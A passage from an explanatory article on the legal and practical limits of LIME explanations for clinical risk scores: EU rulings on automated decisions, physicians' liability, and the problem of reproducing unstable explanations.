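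The words "actually applied" are a further difficulty, because LIME describes a surrogate fitted to the model. Where the surrogate fits poorly, as in the example of the two drugs, the list may not describe the procedure that produced the score. The court did not consider LIME, so it remains unclear how closely a surrogate would have to match the model.

The ruling will not apply to most clinical predictions as long as a clinician makes the decision. However, in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if another organisation draws strongly on it. A hospital where staff nearly always follow a triage score might find it hard to argue that a person made the decision. Relying too heavily on the score could then create a legal duty to explain, as well as putting patients at risk.

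### Who answers for the decision

Doctors have their own legal reasons to care about explanations. Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed ten physicians for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, which starts from the premise that physicians are, and feel, legally responsible for what happens to their patients. The Dutch clinicians in Mingels and Penders' study largely left trust and accountability to their institutions, but reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with uncertainty or errors.

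An on-screen explanation could help or hurt a doctor's case in a dispute. If the list showed that asthma had lowered the predicted risk and the doctor sent the patient home anyway, a lawyer could ask why nobody had questioned that. If the list left asthma out because of its length limit, the doctor would have had no such warning.

Because LIME is unstable, running it again months later could produce a different list from the one the doctor saw. The anaesthesiology review describes reproducibility as a regulatory and ethical requirement for high-stakes decisions, and questions LIME's suitability for this reason. A hospital can partly address the problem by storing each list with the patient's record, the model version and the LIME settings. This would preserve what the doctor saw, but wouldn't show whether the list described the model accurately.
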